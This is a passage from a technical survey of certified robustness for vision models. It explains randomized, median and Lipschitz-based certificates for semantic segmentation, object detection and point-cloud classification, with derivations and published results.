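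| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.28 |
| Cityscapes | 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.47 / 0.15 |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.22 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| Pascal Context | 0.50 | 0.17 / 0.03 | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.32 |
| Pascal Context | 1.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.15 |

Most of the gain comes at σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, but SegCertify's base model was trained only at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.25, denoising lowers accuracy on Cityscapes by 11 points, even with the stronger transformer. On Pascal Context, the transformer raises accuracy enough for a net gain of 12 points, although the denoiser lowers accuracy when the network stays the same.

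On Cityscapes at σ = 0.50, even the simpler remedy of shrinking the noisy image to half scale gives a higher certified accuracy, 0.86.

The denoiser's low resolution probably explains part of the shortfall. It accepts only 256 × 256 pixel images, so a Cityscapes image must be shrunk to 1/32 of its pixel count before denoising, and enlarging it afterwards does not restore the lost detail. In a further test with an HRNet trained on clean images, certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 0.58 when the network segmented the enlarged image at full scale and 0.78 at quarter scale.

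Denoising in many small steps made the results worse. At σ = 0.50, the transformer's accuracy on Cityscapes fell from 0.65 to 0.52. Diffusion models are built to generate pictures, and with repeated steps they start to alter the scene. In one example, the denoiser removed a flower pot and a person who was reading. If a denoiser removed a person in nearly every run, the votes would agree and SegCertify would certify the wrong label.

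As with image classifiers, denoising means the network doesn't have to be trained on noise. But the denoiser is a second large network that has to process every noisy copy of the image, which made certifying a Cityscapes image about 40% slower.

Medical images gave more favourable results. Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, tested the same combination on five public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopies, again with a denoiser trained on ordinary photographs. They report the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the correct region, divided by the sum of their sizes. On one of the X-ray datasets, the certified scores were:

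| Structure | SegCertify, σ = 0.25 | Denoiser, σ = 0.25 | SegCertify, σ = 1.00 | Denoiser, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Clavicles | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

As with the street scenes, SegCertify's base model had trained only at σ = 0.25, so its collapse at σ = 1.00 is unsurprising. But the denoiser's own scores for lungs and heart are high even at a radius of 0.67. Large organs with simple outlines remain recognizable under noise that hides the thin clavicles. On skin lesions, the denoiser scored higher than SegCertify even at σ = 0.25, with a Dice score of 0.85 against 0.79.

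These Dice scores exclude the pixels on which the model abstains. A model can therefore abstain on the uncertain edge of an organ without lowering its score, although the edge determines the organ's measured size. SegCertify's certified score of 0.96 for the lungs is higher than the 0.91 its base model reaches on clean images, probably in part because the difficult pixels are excluded.

### One perturbation budget for all pixels

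The certificates so far bound the worst case for each pixel separately. An attacker, however, must choose one perturbation for the whole image, and the perturbation that does the most harm on the left may do little on the right.

Suppose an image has 100 regions, each with one label that depends only on the pixels inside the region, and flipping any label takes a change with a norm of 0.3. An attacker limited to a norm of 0.6 could flip any one of the labels, so separate certificates guarantee nothing at this radius. But the squared norms of changes to different regions add up, so flipping k labels takes a norm of 0.3√k, and the attacker can flip at most four. At least 96 labels survive any such attack, although nobody knows in advance which ones. This kind of guarantee is called a collective certificate.

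The example assumes strict locality, meaning that most of the image has no influence on a given label. Modern segmentation networks combine information from the whole image, so any pixel may influence any label. Separate certificates then cannot rule out that a single change of norm 0.3 flips all 100 labels, so the collective certificate loses its advantage.

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, rely on soft locality instead, where distant pixels may matter but matter less. They smooth each output with its own noise distribution, which can be light near the output and heavy far away. If a label remains stable under heavy noise in a distant region, an attacker needs a large change there to affect it. For Gaussian noise with a separate standard deviation σ_j for each input value, rescaling the inputs turns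 the theorem of Cohen and colleagues into the condition

Σ (δ_j / σ_j)² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))².

Each output has its own condition, with its own σ_j and p_A. The collective certificate bounds how many of these conditions a single δ of a given norm can violate. A 2021 collective certificate that used strict locality is a special case.

For example, take two labels, one in each half of an image. Each gets 90% of the votes under noise of 0.25 in its own half and 1.0 in the other half. A change with a norm of 0.32 can violate either label's condition, but violating both takes a norm of 0.44, so at least one label is safe against an attacker with a budget of 0.4. With noise of 0.25 everywhere and the same vote shares, the certificate could not rule out a change with a norm of 0.32 changing both labels.

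The benefit shrinks if the network depends on the rest of the image. Heavy noise far away makes the votes less consistent, so p_A falls and the condition becomes easier to violate. The method also needs many more samples, because noisy copies drawn for one label can't be reused for a label that requires a different distribution. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, the published implementation used 153,600 noisy copies for one Cityscapes image, whereas SegCertify's published experiments used 100 or 500.

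### Limits on how fast the output can change

The same 2025 paper derives a joint guarantee without noise or locality. Its networks are Lipschitz-constrained, which means a perturbation of norm ε can change the output by at most Lε for a known constant L. The output is the full list of class scores for all pixels. Ordinary networks have no useful such constant, so the design restricts every layer.

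A pixel changes its label only if another class overtakes the leading one. If the leader is ahead by a margin M, this takes a perturbation of norm at least r = M / (√2 L). Because the limit Lε applies to all scores together, an attacker can change a set of pixels only if the sum of their r² is at most ε². To bound the number of changed pixels, the algorithm sorts the pixels by r and adds up the squares, starting from the smallest, until the sum exceeds ε². If each of a million pixels had r = 0.001, no single pixel would be guaranteed to keep its label at ε = 0.1, but at most 10,000 pixels, or 1% of the image, could change together.

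This guarantees that no perturbation of norm up to ε can push the network's pixel accuracy on an image below a stated figure. The guarantee holds with certainty, applies to the network itself and takes a single run. SegCertify's guarantee covers a smoothed model and may fail with probability α, but it identifies which pixels are safe. The Lipschitz bound on accuracy gives only a minimum number of correct pixels, and computing it requires the correct labels. Without them, the same calculation limits how many predicted labels can change.

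The paper compares the two methods on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, counting SegCertify's abstentions as errors:

| Radius | Method | Runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% |

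This comparison is uneven because the Lipschitz results come from a constrained network on the whole test set, while SegCertify's come from an unconstrained network on 100 images. SegCertify's low scores result mainly from the small number of copies. At a radius of 0.17 with 60 copies, even a unanimous vote fails the test for σ = 0.3 or less, so the experiment used σ = 0.4, and accuracy fell to 38.9%. With 120 copies it could use σ = 0.2, and accuracy rose to 84.8%.

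A second experiment applied both methods to the same Lipschitz-constrained network, on small pictures of cats and dogs. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 copies to certify a higher accuracy than the Lipschitz bound did at a radius of 0.1. This is a fairer test of the two bounds, although the network's design favours the Lipschitz method.

A network can have high overall accuracy but very weak guarantees for small classes. For the "person" class on Cityscapes, the Lipschitz network's IoU is 47% without an attack. The guaranteed minimum is 32% at ε = 0.01 and only 4% at ε = 0.1. People cover few pixels, so a budget that can change only a small part of the image may be enough to change most of the pixels that show people. Real attacks may do less damage, because the bound allows every output change of the permitted size, including some that no input could produce.

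### Guarantees for random perturbations

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses conformal inference, a statistical method that predicts the range of new observations from a sample of earlier ones. In its Cityscapes experiment, it randomly draws 921 perturbed copies of the image from a ball of radius r around it and runs the network on each. It measures how far the class scores move from their typical values and uses the second-largest deviation to set a range for every score. A pixel counts as robust if the range for its class lies entirely above the range for every other class.

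With 99.7% confidence, at least 99% of perturbations drawn in the same way leave the labels of all the robust pixels unchanged. This guarantee applies to the original network, but it does not cover a perturbation that an attacker chooses, because the remaining 1% could include every successful attack.

The paper nevertheless compares its share of uncertified pixels with the abstention rates that Anani and colleagues published:

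| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The conformal method leaves about a hundredth as many pixels uncertified at a radius of 0.17, but mainly because its task is much easier. In an image with 6.3 million input values, a random perturbation's component along any particular harmful direction is typically about 1/2,500 of its length, whereas an attacker can use the full length. Making the radius almost five times as large hardly changes the conformal figures, which suggests that random perturbations of this size barely affect the network. The conformal experiment also checks labels on a grid of 256 × 512 positions, a sixteenth of the original image's pixel count.

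The result is useful where perturbations are random and follow the sampled distribution, as some sensor noise might. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee differs from those of the smoothing methods. It leaves extending the guarantee to changes in the perturbation distribution for future work.

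## Object detection by median smoothing

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image. For every box, it returns a class label, a confidence score and the positions of the left, top, right and bottom edges (x1, y1, x2 and y2). In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) replaced the majority vote with a median to build what they believed to be the first certified defence for object detectors.

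SegCertify can count votes because every noisy run labels the same pixels. A detector returns a list of boxes that varies in length and has no particular order, so there are no fixed items to vote on. The positions of box edges also rarely repeat exactly from run to run. Rounding them would not fix this, because an edge near a rounding boundary would still alternate between two values.

Noise can also make boxes appear or disappear. A detector first produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects. It discards those with low scores, keeps the highest-scoring one, removes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats the last two steps with the remaining candidates. This filtering is called non-maximum suppression. A little noise can push a faint object's score below the cutoff or give a different candidate the highest score.

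Chiang and colleagues treat the whole detection procedure as a function that returns numbers, which turns detection into regression (predicting numbers instead of classes). Their proof does not depend on the detector's internals, and the detector needs no retraining.

### Why the mean gives loose bounds

The obvious way to smooth a number is to average it over the noise. If the number always lies between a lowest value l and a highest value u, the theorem for labels can be adapted to the average. Rescale the number to the range from 0 to 1, so that its mean m becomes the share s = (m − l)/(u − l). Under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the new mean lies between

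l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ) and l + (u − l) Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ε/σ).

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44. Suppose an image is 640 pixels wide and the left edge of a box has a mean position of 320. The formula then guarantees only that the mean stays between 48 and 592, a range that covers most of the image's width.

The range is this wide because the formula uses only the mean. Every noisy run may have placed the edge between 316 and 324, but a detector that returned 0 in half of the runs and 640 in the other half would have the same mean. A perturbation could raise that detector's share of 640s to 92.5%, so the bound has to allow for this.

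The bound also depends on where the object is. For an edge with a mean position of 32, near the side of the image, the range is 1 to 268, about half as wide. Objects in the middle therefore get the weakest guarantees. If a predicted number has no upper limit, its mean has no upper bound.

### Bounds from percentiles

The median is the value that half of the noisy runs fall at or below. A few extreme runs barely affect it, and how far an attacker can move it depends on how close the runs' results are to each other.

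Let q be the value that a box coordinate stays at or below in a share p of the noisy runs on the clean image x. The question "is the coordinate at most q?" has only two answers, so the detector together with this question is an ordinary two-class classifier. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to it. On an attacked image x + δ, the share of runs that answer yes is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

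Now choose p = Φ(ε/σ). For every δ with a norm below ε, the share is then at least Φ(0), or one half. At least half of the runs on the attacked image stay at or below q, so their median cannot be higher than q. The same argument with the question "is the coordinate at least q?" gives the lower bound. The median on the attacked image therefore lies between two percentiles of the runs on the clean image,

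Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).

With ε/σ = 1.44, the bounds on the median are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the noisy runs. If all noisy runs place the edge between 316 and 324, its median position stays in that range under every permitted attack. The lowest 7.5% and highest 7.5% of the runs could be arbitrarily far off without changing the bounds.

In median smoothing, the user chooses the radius first, and the calculation returns the range within which the output must stay. A larger radius widens this range by moving the two percentiles that bound it outwards. A certificate for a label instead computes the radius from the votes.

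The exact percentiles are unknown, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them from 2,000 noisy copies. For the upper bound, they sort the 2,000 values of a coordinate and choose one that almost certainly lies at or above the true 92.5th percentile. The number of values below that percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of about 1,850 and a standard deviation of about 12, so the 1,850th value would be too low about half of the time. Using roughly the 1,900th value instead reduces this chance to 1 in 100,000, the failure probability they chose. The lower bound is roughly the 100th value.

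A box needs ten such bounds, two for each edge and two for the label, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 1 in 10,000. For an image with 50 possible boxes, that chance is at most 0.5%. The sample count also limits the radius. With σ = 0.25, 2,000 copies and the same failure probability per bound, there is no finite upper bound when ε exceeds about 0.63, because even the largest of the 2,000 values might lie below the required percentile.

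### From four ranges to one box

Detection benchmarks count a box as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Chiang and colleagues require an IoU above 0.5, a common threshold.

Take a pedestrian whose true box runs from 100 to 200 horizontally and from 100 to 300 vertically, and suppose that the noisy runs give these medians and bounds:

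| Edge | True position | Median | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (x1) | 100 | 106 | 98 | 114 |
| Top (y1) | 100 | 104 | 96 | 112 |
| Right (x2) | 200 | 208 | 201 | 216 |
| Bottom (y2) | 300 | 296 | 284 | 306 |

The median box has an IoU of 0.84 with the true one. If one edge moves while the other three stay fixed, the IoU rises until that edge reaches its true position and then falls, so its lowest value is at one end of the edge's range. This holds for every edge, so the worst case can be found by checking the 2⁴ = 16 boxes that combine a lower or upper bound for each of the four. If the bounds are so wide that the left edge could pass the right one, or the top edge the bottom one, the worst-case IoU is zero.

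In this example, the worst of the 16 boxes has its left edge at 114, right edge at 216, top at 112 and bottom at 284. It is shifted to the right and squeezed vertically, and its IoU is 0.65. The box is certified because no perturbation with a norm below 0.36 can reduce the IoU to 0.5. Small objects need much tighter bounds. For a more distant pedestrian, 40 pixels wide and 80 tall, the same uncertainty in pixels would reduce the worst-case IoU to 0.34 or less, and the certificate would fail.

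This check requires the true box, so it measures robustness on a test set. On a new image, the method can still bound each edge, but it cannot determine whether the box is correct.

### Turning a list into fixed entries

Percentiles make sense only if each number represents the same quantity in every run. Chiang and colleagues therefore convert each list of boxes into a vector with a fixed number of entries, each with room for one box. They sort the boxes, place them in the entries in that order, and fill the unused entries with infinity. Each box's label is coded as an integer and added as a fifth coordinate after the four edges. The label is certified only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

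Infinity works as a filler because the median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the runs are empty. If an entry is empty in 30% of the runs, its median is still the position of a box, whereas its mean would be infinite. If it is empty in more than half of the runs, the median is infinite and the smoothed detector returns no box there. With bounds at about the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample, a box that is missing in 30% of the runs has an infinite upper bound, so an attack might remove it. A box that appears in only 10% of the runs is absent from the smoothed output, but its lower bound is finite, so an attack might make it appear.

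Missing boxes also disturb their neighbours. Suppose that an image shows a bicycle, a car and a person, sorted from left to right, and that the detector finds the car and the person in every run but misses the bicycle in 30% of them. When the bicycle is missing, every later box moves forward by one entry:

| Entry | Left edge, bicycle found | Left edge, bicycle missed | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
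| 1 | 50 (bicycle) | 300 (car) | 50 to 300 |
| 2 | 300 (car) | 500 (person) | 300 to 500 |
| 3 | 500 (person) | ∞ (empty) | 500 to ∞ |

None of the three entries gets a useful bound, even though two of the objects never moved. The labels change along with the positions, so they don't get useful bounds either.

Chiang and colleagues limit this damage by binning, which divides the boxes into groups before sorting them and gives each group its own entries. If each class has its own group, a missing bicycle no longer affects the car or the person, whose left edges stay at exactly 300 and 500. The method also divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and groups the boxes by the cell that contains their centre. In a crowd, several people may still share a group, and one who is detected in only some runs can shift the others' entries. Binning can also cause instability. A box whose centre lies near a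 grid line may fall into one cell in some runs and the neighbouring cell in others, and a vehicle may be labelled "car" in some runs and "truck" in others. In both cases, each of the two groups has an entry that is empty in many runs.

Within a group, the boxes can be sorted by score or by position. Scores change with the noise, so two objects with similar scores often switch order, while positions change less.

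A denoiser first cleans each noisy copy, as in Salman and colleagues' work on classifiers. The base model includes both the denoiser and the conversion into entries.

### Results on everyday photographs

The main experiments tested YOLOv3, a fast detector, on 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. YOLOv3 had been trained on COCO without added noise. Other experiments used Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN for comparison.

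The benchmark metric is average precision (AP), which averages precision over different levels of recall. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Lowering the score cutoff lets through more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

To compute certified AP, Chiang and colleagues count a detection as correct only if its label is certified and its worst-case IoU exceeds 0.5. Certified recall is the number of these detections divided by the number of true objects. Certified precision is the same number divided by the most boxes the smoothed detector could return under any permitted attack, including boxes absent from the clean output. They compute both at five score cutoffs and take the area under the resulting step curve as a lower bound on certified AP.

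These were the results in 2020, at ε = 0.36:

| Detector | AP, undefended | AP, smoothed | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's average precision by about a third even without an attack. Some of this loss may come from how the score was measured. The smoothed score equals the area under five steps drawn from the published precision and recall values, which slightly underestimates the area under a full curve.

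Certified AP is low mainly because it combines a lower bound on correct boxes with an upper bound on total boxes. At the highest score cutoff, the smoothed YOLOv3 returns about 23 boxes for every 100 true objects on clean images, and 21 of them are correct. Under attack, the certificate guarantees only 11 of these 21 and allows for as many as 38 boxes in total, so certified precision is 30%, compared with 92% on clean images.

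Precision also falls faster than recall as the permitted perturbation grows. Chiang and colleagues measured this on 500 images at the same cutoff:

| ε | Percentiles that bound the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

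Without an attack, precision on these images was 89.3% and recall was 16.1%. At ε = 0.50, a box that appears in only a few percent of the runs counts as a possible false detection.

Without smoothing, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN perform slightly better than YOLOv3, but their certified scores are less than half of YOLOv3's. Chiang and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. They used the sorting and binning settings that worked best for YOLOv3 on all three detectors, which may account for part of the difference.

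The choice of settings matters a great deal. Each cell below gives the smoothed AP of YOLOv3, then the certified AP:

| Binning | Sorted by score | Sorted by position | Sorted by position, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.60% / 1.24% | 21.51% / 1.24% | 5.85% / 0.14% |
| By label | 25.27% / 2.67% | 29.75% / 3.32% | 8.58% / 0.32% |
| By location | 27.48% / 3.23% | 28.90% / 2.67% | 8.03% / 0.32% |
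| By both | 30.32% / 3.97% | 32.04% / 4.18% | 9.49% / 0.44% |

The best configuration appears in both sets of results with slightly different figures. Using both kinds of binning more than triples certified AP. It also raises the clean score by half, because shifted entries distort the medians as well as the bounds.

The denoiser makes the largest difference. Without it, the smoothed detector loses about 70% of its clean AP and about 90% of its certified AP. A detector trained on noisy images might do better, but Chiang and colleagues wanted a method that works without retraining.

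The radius is also small. On a 640 × 480-pixel image, a perturbation of norm 0.36 spread evenly over all colour values changes each by about a tenth of one step on the 255-step scale.

### A loose certificate or a weak attack

Chiang and colleagues also attacked their best smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early attack that tries to make a detector misclassify the objects it has found. Within the certified radius, the attack lowered recall by only 1.1%. They concluded that the detector is probably much more robust than its certificate guarantees.

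The certificate is probably loose, regardless of what the attack achieved. The proof assumes the worst possible base model for each coordinate separately. It then assumes that a single perturbation can push all four edges of every box in the image to their worst positions at once. Median smoothing for object detection has no counterpart to the collective certificates for segmentation.

But the attack was also weak. It took 20 steps and estimated the direction of each from five noisy copies, so it used 100 copies in all, a twentieth of the number used for a single smoothed prediction. The noise is hundreds of times larger than the permitted perturbation, so an estimate from five copies is likely to be mostly random. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) gave DAG 100 steps so that the attack would use its full budget. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, DAG reduced the average precision of the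 undefended detector FCOS on driving scenes from 78.7% to 37.3%. This budget was almost three times as large and the detector was not smoothed, so the two results are not directly comparable. Chiang and colleagues do not report how their own attack performed on the undefended YOLOv3, which would have shown how much damage it could do.

The attack, DAG, also tries to change labels, whereas the smoothed detector's weak point may be a box that appears in about half of the runs. If an attack made such a box appear in slightly fewer than half, the later entries in its group could shift. The experiment also measured only recall, so it did not count false boxes, even though certified precision falls further than certified recall. The certificate is probably loose, but the drop of 1.1% is poor evidence of how loose. A convincing test would use many more noisy copies per step and target the boxes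 that appear in about half of the runs.

### Certified detection since 2020

No newer smoothing certificate for object detection in ordinary images appears to have been published since median smoothing. In their July 2026 review of certified detection, Lébé and colleagues list it as the only smoothing method, and they describe its 2,000 detector runs per image as an obstacle for systems that have to react quickly. Other researchers have certified detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner, but those certificates cover transformations such as rotation.

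Lébé and colleagues describe two alternatives that analyse the network itself, but neither can yet handle large detectors and datasets. One, from 2025, bounds the worst-case IoU of detectors that find a single object. The other certifies an airport runway detector on 128 × 128 pixel crops.

Lébé and colleagues limit how fast a detector's internal outputs can change, as the Lipschitz-constrained networks for segmentation do. On the driving scenes, their version of FCOS scored 74.7% without an attack, four points less than ordinary FCOS, and 72.8% under the DAG attack. These are measured scores without a robustness guarantee. The researchers did not constrain the final layers that compute box positions, and they note that box positions, overlap matching and non-maximum suppression make certificates hard to obtain.

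Median smoothing also works for other numerical outputs. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies it with a denoiser to models that rate image quality, which need no sorting or binning because they return one number. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses the mean instead. The user chooses how far the output may move, rather than the radius, and the method searches for the largest radius within which the output stays that close to the clean prediction.

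*TrajRS* (2026) certifies models that predict where a pedestrian will walk. It tests whether a predicted path stays within a set distance of the true one, and the certificate is a lower bound on the probability that it does. One version applies the test to the best of several predicted paths, and a stricter version applies it to all of them. Like the IoU check for boxes, the test requires knowing the correct answer, here the true path. Sentences have no median because they cannot be sorted like numbers, so center smoothing uses a measure of distance between outputs instead.

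Certificates against adversarial patches address a different threat, in which the attacker changes the pixels in one small region at will, for example with a printed sticker, to make the detector miss an object. Changing a patch of 32 × 32 pixels from black to white is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 55, more than 150 times the radius that Chiang and colleagues certify. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) compares an ordinary detector with a second model that estimates where objects are and that a patch can influence only locally. If the second model finds an object that matches none of the detector's boxes, the system raises an alarm, so it is guaranteed either to detect part of the object or to warn the user. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) divides the image along each of 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, covers one side at a time, and runs the detector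 on the rest. Some of these 120 masks hide the whole patch, and the detector can then find the object from clean pixels. With the same base detector on the Pascal VOC photographs, ObjectSeeker certified 68.0% of objects against a patch far away from them and 22.5% against one placed on them, compared with 31.2% and 10.4% for DetectorGuard. Average precision without an attack fell by about one point. These percentages are far higher than the certified recall under median smoothing, but the condition is much weaker, since a box counts if it has the right label and covers any part of the object. Neither method protects against faint changes spread over the whole image, because no mask can remove them.

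## Point clouds with points moved, added or deleted

A point cloud describes a three-dimensional shape by a set of points on its surface. Each point has three coordinates and sometimes a colour or a surface normal, the direction the surface faces there. Laser scanners on cars and robots produce point clouds, and researchers also sample them from computer-designed objects. The points have no order and do not lie on a grid. PointNet, a widely used network for point clouds, computes features for each point and keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, so its output does not depend on their order.

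Some attacks shift every point slightly, as a faint perturbation changes every pixel of an image. Others change only a few points, but the attacker can move them anywhere, delete them or insert new ones. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) found in *PointCert* that adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 could substantially reduce the accuracy of an undefended classifier. PointNet's design may be part of the reason, since one far-off point can supply the largest value for many features.

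Gaussian smoothing gives useful certificates against small shifts of all the points but almost none against arbitrary changes to a few. Methods that do certify against such changes vote over subsets of the points instead of noisy copies of the whole cloud.

### Gaussian noise on the coordinates

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged to small shifts of the points. A cloud of N points is a list of 3N numbers, the noise perturbs each number, and the certified radius R bounds the ℓ2 norm of all coordinate changes together.

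In 2021, Fischer and colleagues applied SegCertify to part segmentation on ShapeNet, a collection of computer-designed objects. The model knows what the object is and has to assign each of 2,048 points to a part, such as the leg or the seat of a chair. They centred each object and scaled it so that its furthest point was at distance 1. The base models were versions of PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, trained at the same noise level as in certification. Some received only coordinates, while others also received surface normals, to which the smoothing added no noise. These are the results on 100 clouds, with accuracy first and the abstention rate second:

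| σ | τ | Noisy copies | R | Coordinates only | With normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.62 / 32% | 0.78 / 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 / 56% | 0.62 / 35% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.47 / 44% | 0.67 / 21% |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.41 / 54% | 0.61 / 30% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.30 / 67% | 0.53 / 41% |

Undefended models reached an accuracy of 0.90 without normals and 0.91 with them. At σ = 0.25, training on noise lowered these figures to 0.81 and 0.86, and certification lowered them further to 0.62 and 0.78. Certification reduced accuracy more here than on Cityscapes, where the smoothed model was only three points less accurate than its base model.

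Noise harms a point cloud more than an image because it moves the points. A noisy pixel changes colour but stays in place, and its neighbours still mostly show the same object. With σ = 0.25 on each coordinate, a point typically moves by about 0.43, in an object that extends at most 1 from its centre. A point from a chair leg may land on the seat, where the label "leg" no longer fits its position. Its normal still points sideways, which helps the model recognize it as part of a leg.

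The votes are therefore less unanimous than in street scenes. When Fischer and colleagues raised τ from 0.75 to 0.95 on Cityscapes images at quarter scale and σ = 0.25, accuracy fell by one point. On point clouds without normals, it falls by 21 points. Adding more noise is a better way to get a larger radius than raising τ. A model trained and certified at σ = 0.50 with τ = 0.85 has the same accuracy as one at σ = 0.25 with τ = 0.95, but it has a larger radius and needs only a tenth of the noisy copies.

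For the results with normals, the certificate treats the normals as fixed, so it covers only attacks that change the coordinates alone. Software often estimates a scanned object's normals from its points. In that case, moving the points also changes the normals, and the certificate no longer applies.

A radius of 0.17, spread evenly over 2,048 points, allows each point to move by about 0.004. On a chair that extends 50 centimetres from its centre, this is about 2 millimetres. The attacker could instead use the whole radius to move a single point by 8 centimetres.

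### Why a radius covers so few arbitrary changes

Suppose that an attacker can move each point by at most a distance η. Moving t points that far gives a perturbation with a norm of η√t, so a certificate with radius R covers

t = ⌊R²/η²⌋

points, where the brackets mean rounding down. A radius of 0.5 covers 25 points that move by 0.1 each, but none that move by 1. Making η ten times as large divides the number of points by a hundred.

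If a point may move anywhere, η is the largest distance between two possible positions. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) sets η to 2√3, or about 3.46, for ModelNet40, a standard benchmark of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. This is the diagonal of a cube with sides of length 2, and certifying against a change to one point would take a radius that large. The paper's baseline is Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.5. With 10,000 votes, the number the paper uses for its own method, the baseline's radius cannot exceed about 1.6. Reaching 3.46 would take more than four trillion unanimous votes. The baseline's certified accuracy was therefore bound to be 0%, however good the base model was.

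Added or deleted points are a more basic problem, because the theorem compares x with x + δ, and adding δ cannot change the number of points in a cloud.

### Voting over random subsets

PointGuard, by Liu and colleagues, classifies many random subsets of k points from the cloud and returns the most common label, without adding noise. A few adversarial points can affect only the subsets that contain them, and if k is small, most subsets contain none.

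Let the attacker modify r of the N points. A random subset misses all of them with probability

q = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of N. For small r this is close to (1 − r/N)^k. Now draw the same subset from the clean and the attacked cloud. The two differ only if the subset contains a modified point, which happens with probability 1 − q. The leading label can therefore lose at most 1 − q of the vote, and a rival can gain at most 1 − q. The leader stays ahead if its original lead over the runner-up is larger than 2(1 − q).

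With 1,024 points, subsets of 16 and 10 modified points, q is about 0.85, so a lead of more than about 0.29 is enough, wherever the 10 points go. The required lead grows with the number of modified points and reaches 1, the largest possible, when q is one half. With subsets of 16, this happens once the attacker controls about 4% of the points.

Liu and colleagues derived their bound with the kind of worst-case argument Cohen and colleagues used for Gaussian noise, and proved that no larger guarantee is possible without knowledge of the base model. For modified points, their bound requires exactly the lead derived above. The worst base model gives every subset containing any of the r modified points the leader's label before the attack and the rival's label afterwards, so the leader loses a vote and the rival gains one for each of these subsets.

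Insertions and deletions require only about half that lead. An inserted point creates new subsets that may favor another label, but every subset of the original points remains possible and keeps its label. A deleted point removes subsets that may have supported the leading label, but the attacker cannot replace them. In the same example, 10 insertions require a lead of about 0.17, and 10 deletions require about 0.15. If the attacker may combine all three kinds of change, the bound uses the worst case over every possible size of the attacked cloud.

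Like CERTIFY, PointGuard estimates the vote shares by sampling. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 subsets of 16 points and a failure probability of 0.0001. On ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per object, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% when the attacker could modify 30 points. By the formula above, certifying an object against 30 modified points requires a lead of about 0.42. An existing attack with the same limit reduced an undefended PointNet's accuracy to 0%.

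PointGuard certified 73.4% of objects against every possible deletion of 50 points and 53.5% against every possible deletion of 150. DUP-Net, an empirical defence that discards outlying points, scored 57.7%, only about four points higher, when one particular attack deleted 150 points.

These results depend on a classifier that can recognize an object from 16 points. Liu and colleagues trained the base model on random subsets, which raised certified accuracy substantially. Subset size plays a role similar to σ in Gaussian smoothing. Smaller subsets tolerate more adversarial points but contain less of the shape, which lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

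PointGuard does not protect against small shifts of the whole cloud, because if every point moves even slightly, every subset contains modified points and q is zero. Its certificates therefore cover almost entirely different attacks from those of Gaussian smoothing. PointGuard remains a reference point for certified defences in this field, and *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) uses it as its example of one.

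### Fixed subsets and a certificate without chance

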